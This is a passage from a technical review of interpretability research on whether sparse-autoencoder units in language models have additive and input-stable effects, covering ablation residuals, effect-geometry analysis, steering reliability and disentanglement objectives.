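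This variation is all within one prompt. SAR does not measure how a unit's effects differ between prompts. Measuring that would require comparing the output changes from removing the unit on many inputs (its effect cloud).

### How large the residuals were

The median SAR₁ over prompts was positive in all 57 combinations of model, layer and task that Ma and colleagues tested. Any interaction at all makes SAR₁ positive, so the sizes of the medians are more informative than their sign. In the 18 main combinations, the medians ranged from 0.015 (naming the right person in Mistral) to 0.082 (choosing a pronoun in Llama), so additive models explained about 92 to 98% of the variation. By the inequality above, the units' effects would vary by roughly 18 to 42% of their typical size, or more if groups of three or more units interact.

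These numbers are approximate. SAR was estimated on held-out subsets, so it includes some error from fitting the coefficients. Drawing new subsets for the same prompts typically changed the estimate by about 14%. The choice of prompts matters more. For pronouns in Mistral, the median was 0.024 on the first 100 prompts and 0.049 on all 1,000. The ranking of tasks also differed between models, but in all three models, repeating a name and choosing a verb form had lower residuals than completing a fact.

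The residual also grows with the number of units under test. On the number comparison task in Gemma-3 1B, it rose from 0.046 with 6 units to 0.087 with 20. Many SAEs have more than 20 active units on a single token. Selecting units by activation value may also leave out some that matter a lot, like the California unit in Claude 3 Sonnet.

### Predicting which combinations have the largest effects

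Choosing a combination of units may only require knowing which combinations have larger effects. Ma and colleagues prove that a small residual limits the errors in such a ranking. The ordering error is based on the squared difference between the readouts of two randomly drawn subsets. It is the share of these squared differences that comes from pairs the model puts in the wrong order or predicts to be equal. For the best model of order r, the ordering error is never larger than SARᵣ.

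If the true difference between two readouts is 3 and the model predicts a difference of zero or less, its error is at least 3. The squared errors are therefore at least as large as the squared true differences for pairs the model puts in the wrong order, and averaging both over all pairs gives the bound.

A good ranking doesn't show that the units have stable effects. In the toy network, the additive model predicts −0.75, 1.75, 2.75 and 5.25 for readouts of 0, 1, 2 and 6. These predictions are in the correct order even though SAR₁ is 0.11.

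This matters for interpreting the ranking results, which look very good. The researchers measured rank fidelity, their term for the Spearman rank correlation between predicted and actual readouts on the held-out subsets. Averaged over the 18 combinations, rank fidelity was already 0.9782 for the first-order models and rose to 0.9959 with pairwise terms. It increased in every combination and in all 20 ways of dividing the subsets between fitting and testing.

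The additive model's errors are clearer on other measures of the same predictions. It wrongly predicted whether the readout would rise or fall relative to the intact model in up to 13% of held-out subsets, depending on the combination. For verb forms in Mistral, adding pairwise terms reduced this error rate from 12.0% to 4.8%. When the researchers used each model to pick the subset with the highest readout, the additive model's choice was below the best available by an average of 2.7% of the range, compared with 0.5% for the pairwise model.

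A model with 137 coefficients might do better than one with 17 just because it is more flexible. To check this, Ma and colleagues replaced the 120 pairwise terms with 120 terms for randomly chosen groups of three. The pairwise models ranked the held-out subsets better in all 18 combinations, so the pairwise terms capture something about the network.

An SAE's reconstruction error did not predict how well the additive model would work. Across six SAEs for the same layer of Gemma-3 1B, the correlation between reconstruction error and the share of wrongly predicted directions was between −0.11 and −0.01 on three tasks. SAR₁'s correlation with that share was between 0.27 and 0.43, but some correlation is expected because both come from the errors of the same fitted models.

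### Would any other coordinates do as well?

A small residual might have little to do with the SAE. If the later layers respond almost linearly to changes of this size, any way of splitting the vector would give nearly additive effects. Ma and colleagues therefore compared the 16 learned contributions with random rotations of them that have the same sum.

Such a rotation is easiest to see with three contributions, δ₁, δ₂ and δ₃. One possible set of replacements is

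- −⅓δ₁ + ⅔δ₂ + ⅔δ₃
- ⅔δ₁ − ⅓δ₂ + ⅔δ₃
- ⅔δ₁ + ⅔δ₂ − ⅓δ₃

The three pieces still add up to δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ and span the same space. But removing the first piece takes away two thirds of δ₂ and δ₃ and increases δ₁ by a third. The researchers kept and removed such pieces in the same way as the learned contributions, using eight rotations for each of 100 prompts. The table gives the median SAR₁ for the learned units, then for the rotations.

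| Task | Gemma-3 4B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating a name | 0.041 / 0.083 | 0.023 / 0.058 | 0.059 / 0.166 |
| Verb form | 0.033 / 0.076 | 0.022 / 0.120 | 0.019 / 0.070 |
| Pronoun | 0.039 / 0.081 | 0.024 / 0.141 | 0.109 / 0.149 |
| Factual statement | 0.056 / 0.094 | 0.055 / 0.133 | 0.080 / 0.138 |
| Naming the right person | 0.021 / 0.024 | 0.016 / 0.038 | 0.049 / 0.079 |
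| Comparing numbers | 0.022 / 0.032 | 0.065 / 0.066 | 0.063 / 0.178 |

The learned units have the lower residual in all 18 comparisons. The relative difference is largest for pronouns and verb forms in Mistral, where the rotations' residuals are more than five times as high (0.1196 against 0.0218 for verb forms). The difference is negligible for number comparison in the same model, where the learned units have a lower residual than the median of their rotations on only 54% of prompts.

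The rotations leave the network, the original vector and the space of possible edits unchanged, so the difference must come from how the coordinates divide up the vector. The average size of the edits doesn't explain it either, because when each piece stays with probability one half, the edited vectors have the same mean and covariance in both versions. The network's response is therefore closer to a sum in the SAE's coordinates than in typical random ones.

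Even so, the rotated pieces never had a median residual above 0.18. Effects in arbitrary coordinates were therefore at least 82% additive at the median, which suggests that much of the additivity comes from the later layers rather than from the SAE. The comparison also leaves open whether these units are better than neurons, principal components or the units of another SAE. The SAE gives a description of the network in which interactions are smaller, but it does not remove them from the network itself, which is the same throughout.

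Part of the difference may come from testing units only as present or absent. Suppose the readout is the square of the amount of δ₁ present and depends on nothing else. The learned unit is either at 0 or at 1, so the readout is 0 or 1 and SAR₁ is zero. Subsets of the three rotated pieces can contain other amounts of δ₁, such as ⅓ or 4/3, and their SAR₁ is 0.23. The rotation has turned one unit's nonlinear effect into an interaction between pieces. If a few large contributions with nonlinear effects dominate the readout, the learned units would look better for this reason, without any difference in how they interact with each other. The rotation experiment can't distinguish this explanation from a real difference in how the units interact.

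### The choice of layer

The 18 main results come from one layer of each model (22 in Gemma, 24 in Mistral and 21 in Llama), and residuals are often much larger at other layers. In Mistral, the residual for repeating a name fell from 0.177 at layer 8 to 0.020 at layer 24. In Llama, the residual for comparing numbers was 0.32 at layer 8, which implies that the units' effects varied by about as much as their average size.

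The comparison with rotations showed that part of this decline comes from having fewer layers left to pass through. The learned units still had lower residuals than the rotations in all 33 combinations of model, task and layer. Late interactions are usually simpler as well as smaller, since pairs of units explained a larger share of the residual with depth in all nine comparisons. For naming the right person in Mistral, that share rose from 34% to 76%.

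Llama doesn't follow the pattern at every layer. Its residual for repeating a name was 0.20 at layer 8, 0.045 at layer 21 and 0.26 at layer 27. On all four tasks measured at several layers, layer 21 had a lower residual than the earliest and latest layers tested. The main results for Llama come from layer 21, so they describe an unusually additive layer.

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, found the opposite trend with depth when they removed attention heads instead of SAE units. They zeroed random subsets of heads in early, middle and late groups of layers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and recorded the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about American history. They divided the variation in accuracy into single-head effects and interactions, using the same kind of decomposition as the SAR theorem. Interactions accounted for a markedly larger share in deeper layers,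 particularly interactions between heads in the same layer.

The two results need not conflict. A head acts at every token, while Ma and colleagues edited only one, and accuracy changes only when the logits change enough to switch an answer. Butler and colleagues also estimated the shares from decision trees fitted to their measurements. But the contrast makes it hard to claim that interactions generally weaken with depth.

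### Fitted effects and one-at-a-time effects

The coefficients of an additive model differ from the effects measured by ablating units one at a time. In the toy network, removing a from the intact state lowers y by 5, and removing b lowers it by 4. Adding these effects predicts that removing both would take y from 6 to −3, but y actually goes to 0. The predictions for the other three states are correct by construction, so the mean squared error is 9/4 = 2.25, or 43% of the variance. The best additive model, with coefficients of 3.5 and 2.5, leaves only 11% unexplained.

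SAR₁ therefore measures how well some set of fixed effects can predict joint removals. Finding those effects requires many joint removals. A SAR₁ of 0.05 doesn't mean that summing the effects of 16 separate ablations would explain 95% of the variation, and the toy network shows that the error can be four times as large.

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, found that adding up the effects of removing single filters from ResNet-50, an image classifier, predicted the effect of removing many together much less well than adding up scores fitted to joint removals. They treated the network's 22,720 convolutional filters as the units and measured the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class. For each image, they removed a random 5% of the filters at a time and fitted one score per filter to the results.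 Sums of these scores had an average correlation of 0.65 with the results of new removals, compared with 0.34 for sums of the single-filter effects.

The figure of 0.65 is also well below what the residuals for SAE units would suggest, but the experiments differ too much to compare directly. Shah and colleagues removed over a thousand filters together, throughout the network, and had to estimate tens of thousands of scores from 100,000 removals. Their comparison is more useful as a warning that explanations which rank units by separate ablations may predict joint effects poorly, even when a fixed score per unit would do reasonably well.

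### Joint removals in other networks

Few studies test whether the effects of SAE units add. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) observe in *From Isolation to Entanglement* that researchers typically evaluate representations of concepts in isolation. One exception outside language is *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026), a study of Geneformer, a transformer that processes the gene activity of individual cells. Kendiukhov removed SAE units separately and together, and measured the effect on units in a later layer. The combined effect was a median of 0.74 times the sum of the separate effects for pairs, and an average of 0.59 times the sum for triplets. For triplets, it exceeded the sum in only 7 of 5,000 measurements.

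A ratio of 0.74 is compatible with a SAR₁ of 0.05, although it sounds much less additive. Suppose that removing either of two units lowers the readout by 1 and removing both lowers it by 1.48. The interaction is then 0.52 and SAR₁ is 0.06, within the range that Ma and colleagues found for language models. An additive model can therefore explain 94% of the variation even when removing both units has about a quarter less effect than the sum of their separate effects.

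The ratio can make additive effects look redundant because it divides by the sum of their absolute values. If one unit raises the readout by 3 and another lowers it by 1, their joint effect of 2 is additive, but the ratio is 2/4 = 0.5. Some of the apparent redundancy could therefore come from effects with opposite signs. Kendiukhov also chose mostly units associated with the same biological process, where overlap is expected, although the one triplet that combined two processes had a similar ratio (0.56). Each triplet's units came from three different layers, so removing an early unit could also change the later ones. The evidence for triplets comes from eight examples in a single-author preprint.

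*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an even simpler test on nine language models. The researchers split each unit's contribution into two perpendicular parts, then removed each part separately and both together. They measured the increase in the model's prediction loss, summed over 50 units. In GPT-2, the increases were 0.055 and 4.713 for the separate parts, which add up to 4.768, and 4.834 for the whole contributions. The discrepancy was below 1% in two models and reached about 12% in Llama-3.1-8B and Pythia-6.9B. Because these are totals, positive and negative interactions in different units could have cancelled.

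### Adding directions instead of removing them

Additive models did much worse in an experiment on steering. Ma and colleagues took 16 SAE directions that earlier work had selected for improving Llama-3.1 8B's answers on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects. They added 1,024 combinations of these directions, at the strengths used in that work, and measured accuracy on 1,400 questions. They fitted the additive models on half the combinations and tested them on the other half.

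| Measure on new combinations | Additive model | Pairwise model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation unexplained | 0.6424 | 0.3891 |
| Rank fidelity | 0.587 | 0.779 |
| Ordering error | 0.144 | 0.061 |

The additive model left nearly two thirds of the variation unexplained, and adding terms for all 120 pairs still left 39%. The additive model's residual ranged from 0.22 for engineering questions to 0.92 for chemistry. In five subjects, adding the pairwise terms made predictions on new combinations worse, which can happen when a model has many coefficients that the measurements don't determine well.

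This doesn't mean that additions interact ten times as strongly as removals, because the experiments also differed in several other ways. All 16 removals took place in one activation vector, but the 16 steering directions were added at different layers, from layer 12 to layer 30. The network therefore processes each direction through one or two layers before the next is added, and a direction added at layer 12 can change how later layers respond to all the directions added after it.

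Accuracy is also a stricter test of additivity than a logit. Suppose the correct answer's logit is 1 below that of its strongest rival, and each of two directions raises it by 0.6, with the effects adding exactly. Either direction alone leaves the answer wrong, but both together make it correct, so SAR₁ is zero for the logit and one third for accuracy on that question. Averaging over 1,400 questions smooths out some of these jumps, but not necessarily all.

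There is still good reason to expect the effects of adding directions to sum less exactly than the effects of removing contributions. Removing a contribution takes away something the network computed for that input, while steering can push the vector well outside the range that later layers normally process. Removals are more nearly additive at half size, which also supports this expectation. An experiment that added directions at one layer and measured the effect on a logit would show how much this matters.

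Other steering studies report mixed results. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) combined directions for the output language, for answering harmful requests and for conciseness. The combinations worked well when the directions were nearly perpendicular and became less reliable as they grew more similar. Under an affine readout, even parallel directions have additive effects, so the failures must involve the later layers or the scoring of the output. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026), adding more traits weakened each one, and with four traits most methods had no effect or the opposite of the intended effect.

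Deng, Hu and colleagues, in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, had more success with groups of SAE units for concepts, such as countries, and for relations, such as "capital city". Amplifying a concept group and a relation group together produced answers that combined the two, which could happen with or without an interaction. If units for China raise the logits of all words connected with China, and units for "capital city" raise those of all capitals, then "Beijing" receives both increases and can end up with the highest logit through addition alone. Testing for an interaction would require comparing the increase in the logit of "Beijing" when both groups are amplified with the sum of the increases from amplifying each group alone.

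## Across inputs, does one unit keep the same effect?

Ma and colleagues tested each prompt separately. Hoang and colleagues removed the same unit on many different inputs to find out whether its effect stayed the same. They did this for thousands of SAE units, using a method they call Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis (FEGA).

### A cloud of output changes

For each input on which a unit is active, FEGA replaces the model's activation vector with the SAE's reconstruction and runs the remaining layers. It then repeats the run with that unit's activation set to zero and subtracts the first set of logits from the second. The result is a vector with one entry for each of the roughly 256,000 tokens in the vocabulary. A negative entry means setting the unit to zero lowered that token's logit, so the unit had been raising it. The vectors from all the inputs form the unit's effect cloud.

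FEGA rescales each of these vectors to length 1 and compares them by their cosine, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Suppose removing a unit changes two logits by (−2, 0) on one input, (−4, 0) on another and (0, −1) on a third. The first two changes have a cosine of 1, although one is twice as large, and the third has a cosine of 0 with both.

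FEGA then tests for five patterns in the order of the table and gives the unit the first label that fits. The table lists the main conditions, but some tests have more.

| Pattern | Main condition |
|---|---|
| Single direction | The average cosine between pairs of effects is at least 0.80 |
| Axis with two signs | One line accounts for at least 80% of the cloud, with at least 15% of the inputs on each side |
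| Several directions | Two to four clusters, each with an average cosine of at least 0.70, that reappear when part of the data is left out |
| Low-dimensional span | 2, 3, 4 or 8 dimensions account for at least 90% of the cloud |
| Structured deviations | After subtracting the average direction, at least 10% of the cloud remains, and 2 to 4 dimensions account for at least 80% of that |

The percentages are shares of the total squared length. If none of the patterns fits, FEGA checks for a weaker version of one, or labels the cloud diffuse if it spreads over many dimensions. It labels any other cloud "undefined geometry". Units with fewer than eight usable effects get no label.

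A single direction doesn't show that an activation value always has the same effect. The rescaling discards the size of each effect, so a unit would still pass if an activation of 4 lowered a logit by 2 on one input and by 0.1 on another. FEGA flags units whose effects vary a lot in size, but doesn't change their label. The inputs in a cloud also differ in how active the unit is, so a nonlinear response to the unit's own activation could change the direction of its effect even if no other unit had any influence.

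### Value-like and pointer-like units

Whether we should expect a stable effect depends on what the unit does. Hoang and colleagues borrow a distinction from programming, where a variable can hold a value or a pointer to where a value is stored. A value-like unit carries the same information wherever it is active. For example, a unit for Paris is relevant to questions about the capital of France and to comparisons of tourist destinations. A pointer-like unit helps perform the same operation on whatever the prompt supplies.

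Copying is the clearest example of such an operation. One of their prompts contains the random words "attorney impair georgia all berry enlarged" and later repeats the first five. The model should continue with "enlarged", the word that followed them the first time. A unit that helps with copying should raise the logit of "enlarged" on this prompt, and the logit of "apple" or "car" on prompts where those words came next. Its effect on the logits therefore changes from prompt to prompt, even though it does the same job on each.

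The experiments used Gemma-2-2B and three SAEs with about 65,000 units each, all trained on the residual stream after layer 12. The first is a standard ReLU SAE. The second, TopK, keeps only a fixed number of the largest activations, and the third, Matryoshka Batch TopK, learns nested dictionaries of different sizes.

To find pointer-like units, the researchers used four tasks in which the prompt determines the answer: copying, matching trigger words to labels, applying rules about invented categories, and translating words after a few examples. Translation is a mixed case because the model also needs to know the vocabulary. They selected units that were active at the last token on at least 90% of a task's examples, with a similar requirement within groups of related prompts. To find value-like units, they used RAVEL, which tests whether one can change a single fact about a city without changing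 others. They searched for units whose activation values, when copied from a prompt about Tokyo into one about Paris, make the model answer "Japan" without changing attributes such as the language.

The pointer-like units affect performance, at least as groups. Removing the 9 TopK units selected for the trigger-word task reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing random groups of 9 units with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. The effect was much weaker for copying in the ReLU SAE, where accuracy was 95.7% after removing the 5 selected units and 98.3% after removing random groups. These tests don't establish that each unit in a group matters.

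### Single directions are rare

The four tasks and three SAEs produced 239 pointer-like selections, counting a unit once for each task that selected it. Of these, 159 had undefined geometry, 74 were diffuse, 3 had a low-dimensional span and 3 had a single direction.

The value-like units were more varied.

| Outcome | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka Batch TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 12,900 | 2,828 | 3,654 |
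| Too few usable effects | 5,185 | 1,661 | 1,904 |
| Eligible for a label | 7,715 | 1,167 | 1,750 |
| Single direction | 5 | 14 | 6 |
| Axis with two signs | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| Several directions | 0 | 11 | 1 |
| Low-dimensional | 1,078 | 424 | 530 |
| Diffuse | 1,860 | 277 | 452 |
| Undefined | 4,760 | 441 | 759 |

The low-dimensional row combines four of FEGA's labels, including structured deviations and some weaker matches. It covers 14% of the eligible ReLU units, 36% of the TopK units and 30% of the Matryoshka units, but only about 1% of the pointer-like selections. Hoang and colleagues conclude that value-like units have more structured effects.

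Value-like units do not have more stable effects than pointer-like ones. Only 25 of the 10,632 eligible value-like units (0.24%) had a single direction, compared with 3 of 239 pointer-like selections (1.3%). With so few cases the difference may mean little, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if a unit for a fixed piece of information pushed the output the same way each time. Hoang and colleagues suggest that removing a unit for France might favour other countries in one sentence and other languages in another, depending on what the sentence calls for.

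### Thresholds, sample sizes and readouts

The single-direction test is strict. Suppose each effect is the sum of a part that is the same on all inputs and a part that is unrelated from one input to the next. The average cosine is then the fraction of the squared length that comes from the shared part. A unit for which this fraction is 70% fails the test, although each of its effects has a cosine of 0.84 with the common direction. With 64 inputs, it would also fail the other four tests, because no small number of dimensions captures the unrelated parts. Units like this could be among those reported as diffuse or undefined. More than half of the eligible value-like units and two thirds of the pointer-like selections have undefined geometry, so the counts don't show how far most units are from having a stable effect. A distribution of the average cosines would be more informative than the labels.

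The tests for low-dimensional structure can be too lenient when there are few inputs. FEGA uses at most 64 inputs per unit and accepts as few as eight. Eight vectors can't span more than eight dimensions, so eight unrelated effects would meet the published conditions for an eight-dimensional span. With 64 unrelated effects, eight dimensions would account for only an eighth of the variation, and the unit would fail. Pointer-like units are active on nearly every prompt in their task, so they should usually reach the limit of 64. Many value-like units are active much less often, and thousands had fewer than eight inputs. Some of the extra structure in value-like units could therefore come from smaller samples. Hoang and colleagues treat labels based on fewer than 32 inputs as exploratory but still include them in the counts.

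The full-vocabulary readout may also hide a stable effect on the tokens that matter. Suppose that removing a unit lowers the logit of "France" by 3 on every input and moves each of the other logits up or down by 0.01, in a pattern that changes randomly between inputs. "France" contributes 9 to the squared length of the effect, and all the other tokens together contribute about 25.6. The average cosine between effects on different inputs is then 9/34.6, or 0.26, so FEGA would not find one shared direction, even though the effect on "France" is the same every time.

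*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* uses the narrower kind of readout. It removes units whose decoder directions promote recognisable groups of tokens, and measures the logit of the token that each unit should promote most. For comparison, it removes another unit that is active on the same prompt and has a decoder direction of similar length. Removing the first unit changes the logit more in 88 to 100% of pairs, depending on the SAE and layer. But the paper tests each unit on a single prompt that activates it very strongly, so the results don't show whether the effect is the same on other prompts. Testing each unit on many prompts would test the readout objection directly.

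FEGA also lacks a baseline for its main result. Hoang and colleagues used random groups of units only in the accuracy test and did not compute effect clouds for neurons or random directions. Effects with a single direction may be just as rare for those, or rarer. The results are evidence that these SAE units seldom have one fixed effect on the logits, but not that SAEs are worse in this respect than other ways of describing the network.

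Testing late layers would also check FEGA's thresholds and readout. Just before the unembedding, only normalisation remains, so removing a unit should change the logits in almost the same direction on every input. If FEGA didn't find many single directions there, the thresholds or the readout would be at fault. The study covers only layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, which is about halfway through the model, and effects from there pass through many more attention layers and MLPs. Hoang and colleagues suggest studying successive layers next.

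A smaller concern is that they removed units from the SAE's reconstruction, not from the model's own vector as Ma and colleagues did, so the later layers received a less typical input.

### Additive on every input, different between inputs

Ma and colleagues found that additive models explain about 92 to 98% of the variation within a typical prompt, whereas Hoang and colleagues found almost no units with a single direction across prompts. Both findings can be true because the studies measured different things, as a toy version of the copying task shows. Let a be a copying unit and b another unit, each on (1) or off (0). The word to copy is "apple" on input 1 and "car" on input 2.

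| | Logit of "apple" | Logit of "car" |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 3a + b | b |
| Input 2 | b | 3a + b |

Every entry is a plain sum, so SAR₁ is zero for both logits on both inputs. But removing unit a changes the two logits by (−3, 0) on input 1 and by (0, −3) on input 2. These effects are perpendicular, and predicting a's effect on input 2 from its exact effect on input 1 would be wrong for both logits.

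We can measure this by requiring each unit to have the same effect on both inputs. For the logit of "apple", the best shared effects are 1.5 for a and 1 for b. Even with a separate constant for each input, they leave 41% of the variation within the inputs unexplained. Ma and colleagues fitted new effects for every prompt, so their residuals don't include this kind of error.

The slope of a changes because a interacts with something that the experiment on a single input keeps constant. Let c be 1 if the word to copy is "apple" and 0 if it is "car". The two rows of the table then become one formula:

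apple = 3ac + b

car = 3a(1 − c) + b

If experimenters could switch c on and off along with a and b, SAR₁ for "apple" would be 0.29. In a real network, c could be an attention pattern or the contribution of a unit outside the 16 that Ma and colleagues varied. A low SAR therefore means that the selected units interact little with one another when everything else about the prompt is held fixed. It does not measure how they interact with the rest of the prompt.

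Conversely, a unit's effect can be stable across natural inputs even though it interacts with another unit. In y = 2a + b + 3ab, suppose that b is on in every text where a is on. Removing a then always lowers y by 5, although a and b interact in each of those texts. The two kinds of measurement therefore can't replace each other, and neither study applied both to the same units.

Other experiments also fit the pattern that a unit's effect is predictable on a given input but changes between inputs. Guo and colleagues could usually predict the sign of an ablation's effect from the model's gradient, which they computed separately for each prompt. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) reports a similar test of the effect's size. The researchers removed 57 SAE units of Pythia-410M in 303 combinations of unit and text, and measured how far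 the next-token distribution moved. A prediction based on how sensitive the model's output on that text was to small changes had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the measured shift, compared with 0.896 for the activation value alone.

That second figure can be consistent with Noël's finding that activation values hardly predict where removing a unit will matter, because Noël compared tokens for the same unit, while the 303 ablations mix many units. If some units are both more active and more influential than others, the overall correlation can be high even when a unit's activation value hardly predicts how its own effect varies across tokens. The test also leaves out the direction of the effects, so it can't show whether the same tokens gain or lose each time.

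### Steering the same way on every prompt

Researchers noticed this kind of variation in steering before anyone measured effect clouds. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested steering on Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat, using 40 sets of two-option questions about traits such as sycophancy. For each trait, they averaged the difference between the activation vectors for the answer that shows the trait and the answer that doesn't. They then added multiples of this average, from −1.5 to 1.5, to the activation vector at the last token of new questions. Steerability is the slope, as the multiple increases, of the desired answer's logit minus the other answer's logit.

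Average steerability was positive for many traits, but steerability varied widely between questions. For several traits, steering pushed the model in the wrong direction on nearly half of the questions. The result concerns fixed directions in general, since these steering vectors are not SAE units. The readout uses only the two relevant tokens, so random changes in the rest of the vocabulary can't explain the variation.

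The results could also vary this way if the vector had the same effect on the logits every time. Tan and colleagues labelled the answers "A" and "B" and randomised which letter stood for the desired answer. A steering vector that raised the logit of "A" by 1 on every question would work when "A" was the desired answer and backfire when "B" was. They did find such preferences for a letter, or for "Yes" over "No", which explained much of the variation for some traits but left most of it unexplained for others. To succeed on every question, the vector has to act something like a pointer, favouring whichever letter the prompt assigns to the trait.

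They also point out that a direction can work on one kind of input but not on others. A smooth function is always approximately linear over a small enough region, so a successful intervention there is weak evidence that the same direction has the same effect elsewhere. When they changed the system or user prompt, traits that had been easy to steer mostly remained so, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. These correlations are based on each trait's average steerability, which could still vary widely between individual questions.

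Better training prompts don't seem to make steering vectors equally reliable on every input. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), every type of training prompt produced a vector that worked on average, but none was clearly best, and reliability still varied within and between datasets. *IDEEA* (2026) calls using the same vector for every input a central limitation of steering, and proposes choosing the vector according to the input.

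### Units that detect and units that control

Some steering fails simply because the chosen unit has little influence on the relevant output on any prompt. People usually choose an SAE unit by looking at the texts that activate it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, tested how often such a unit also promotes the corresponding words. They compared each unit's decoder direction with the unembedding to find the 20 tokens the unit should promote. The unit's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. Its output score measures how much amplifying the unit on a neutral prompt ("In my experience,") raises the rank and probability of the listed tokens.

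They computed both scores for 100 random units from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Most units scored high on at most one. In the first half of the network, input scores were often high and output scores were close to zero, and in the last third it was the other way round. A layer-8 unit in the smaller model was active on words like "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of nearly zero. Moderate steering with it had no clear effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school". A layer-22 unit that promotes words for hair had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair.

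The FEGA experiments use units from a depth where output scores are typically very low. Units in later layers more often promote an identifiable group of tokens, which is another reason to expect more single directions there.

Choosing units by output score improves steering, but the size of the improvement depends on the baseline. On AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods, Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over the SAE results published by the benchmark's creators. In their own replication, SAEs did better than those published results even without selecting units by output score.

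| Steering score on AxBench (Gemma-2-9B) | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Published result for SAEs | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Replication, all units | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Replication, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The filter raises the score by 86% at layer 20 and by 21% at layer 31 compared with the replication. The rest of the reported improvement comes from other differences between the two experiments, such as the sampled instructions or the language model that graded the texts.

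Later work supports the general point. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that, for several steering methods and tasks, the units whose activations correlate most with a behaviour are not the best ones for producing it. In an example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the unit that ranked first in a statistical analysis of activations barely changed that probability, while removing the one that ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. They picked this example after seeing the results, but sets of units they chose by gradient also had larger average effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation or similar statistics.

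Those prompts were not used in the selection, so at least some of a unit's effect must carry over from one prompt to another. Arad and colleagues' results also suggest some consistency, because units with a high output score on one neutral prompt produced more of their listed tokens across 50 different openings. Both findings concern averages, however. A unit that raises the right logit by 4 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half would look like a useful control in either test, because its average effect is 1.5.

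## Do the usual objectives and scores look at interactions at all?

Researchers trained the SAEs in the experiments above without measuring a single downstream effect. The usual loss, which *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* still gave in August 2026, has two terms:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + β(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

Here h is the model's activation vector, ĥ is the SAE's reconstruction of it, and β sets the strength of the penalty on large activation values. TopK SAEs instead limit the number of active units directly.

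This formula doesn't include the layers after h. Suppose two networks are identical up to layer 12, so they have the same activation vectors there. The later layers compute y = 2a + b in the first network and y = 2a + b + 3ab in the second. An SAE trained on layer 12 would get the same data and learn the same units in both cases, even though a and b interact only in the second network.

Additive effects can therefore only be a by-product of this training. Training does seem to make effects somewhat more additive, since Ma and colleagues found that SAE units interact less than random rotations of them. But in their comparison of six SAEs, effects were not more additive in the SAEs with lower reconstruction error.

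### Penalties on dependence

An older line of work on disentanglement, mostly with images, trains the units together with the network that uses them. Its main tool is the variational autoencoder (VAE). An encoder turns each image x into a probability distribution over a few latent variables z, which are the units, and a decoder rebuilds the image from a random sample of them. The best-known variant, the β-VAE, maximises

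E[log p(x|z)] − β × KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term measures how well the decoder rebuilds the image. The second measures how far the encoder's distribution q(z|x) is from a fixed reference distribution p(z), in which the units are independent. An ordinary VAE has β = 1. According to *Disentangling Learning Representations with Density Estimation* (2023), higher values of β are associated with better disentanglement, and the method works by limiting how much information the units can carry.

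That limit also makes the reconstructions worse. *Disentangling by Factorising* (2018) argues that the extra pressure on information may be neither necessary nor desirable, and proposes FactorVAE, which penalises dependence between the units directly. Its penalty is the total correlation,

TC = KL(q(z) ‖ q(z₁) × q(z₂) × …)

where q(z) is the joint distribution of the units over the whole data set. The product on the right is what that distribution would be if every unit kept its own range of values but had no connection with the others. As *ControlVAE* (2020) notes, the total correlation is zero exactly when the units are independent. FactorVAE estimates it by taking a batch of codes, shuffling each unit's values separately across the batch, and training a second network to distinguish shuffled codes from real ones. *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018)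 independently proposed an equivalent penalty that doesn't need the second network.

Unlike the SAE loss, these objectives do include a computation that comes after the units, namely the decoder. But the reconstruction term depends only on whether the decoder's output is right, not on how the units combined to produce it. The penalty depends only on how the units' values are distributed. (Penalties on the interactions themselves also exist, but they are not part of these objectives.)

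### Two fair coins

Let a and b be the results of two independent fair coin tosses, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Their total correlation is zero, so an independence penalty cannot reduce it further. Let the output be either their product, which is 1 if both coins show heads, or their exclusive-or, which is 1 if exactly one does.

| a | b | Product | Exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
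| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for the product and 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2 for the exclusive-or. Turning a from tails to heads raises the product by 1 when b is heads and leaves it unchanged when b is tails. The same turn raises the exclusive-or by 1 when b is tails and lowers it by 1 when b is heads. SAR₁ is one third for the product and 1, the maximum, for the exclusive-or. Neither coin is correlated with the exclusive-or, although the two together determine it.

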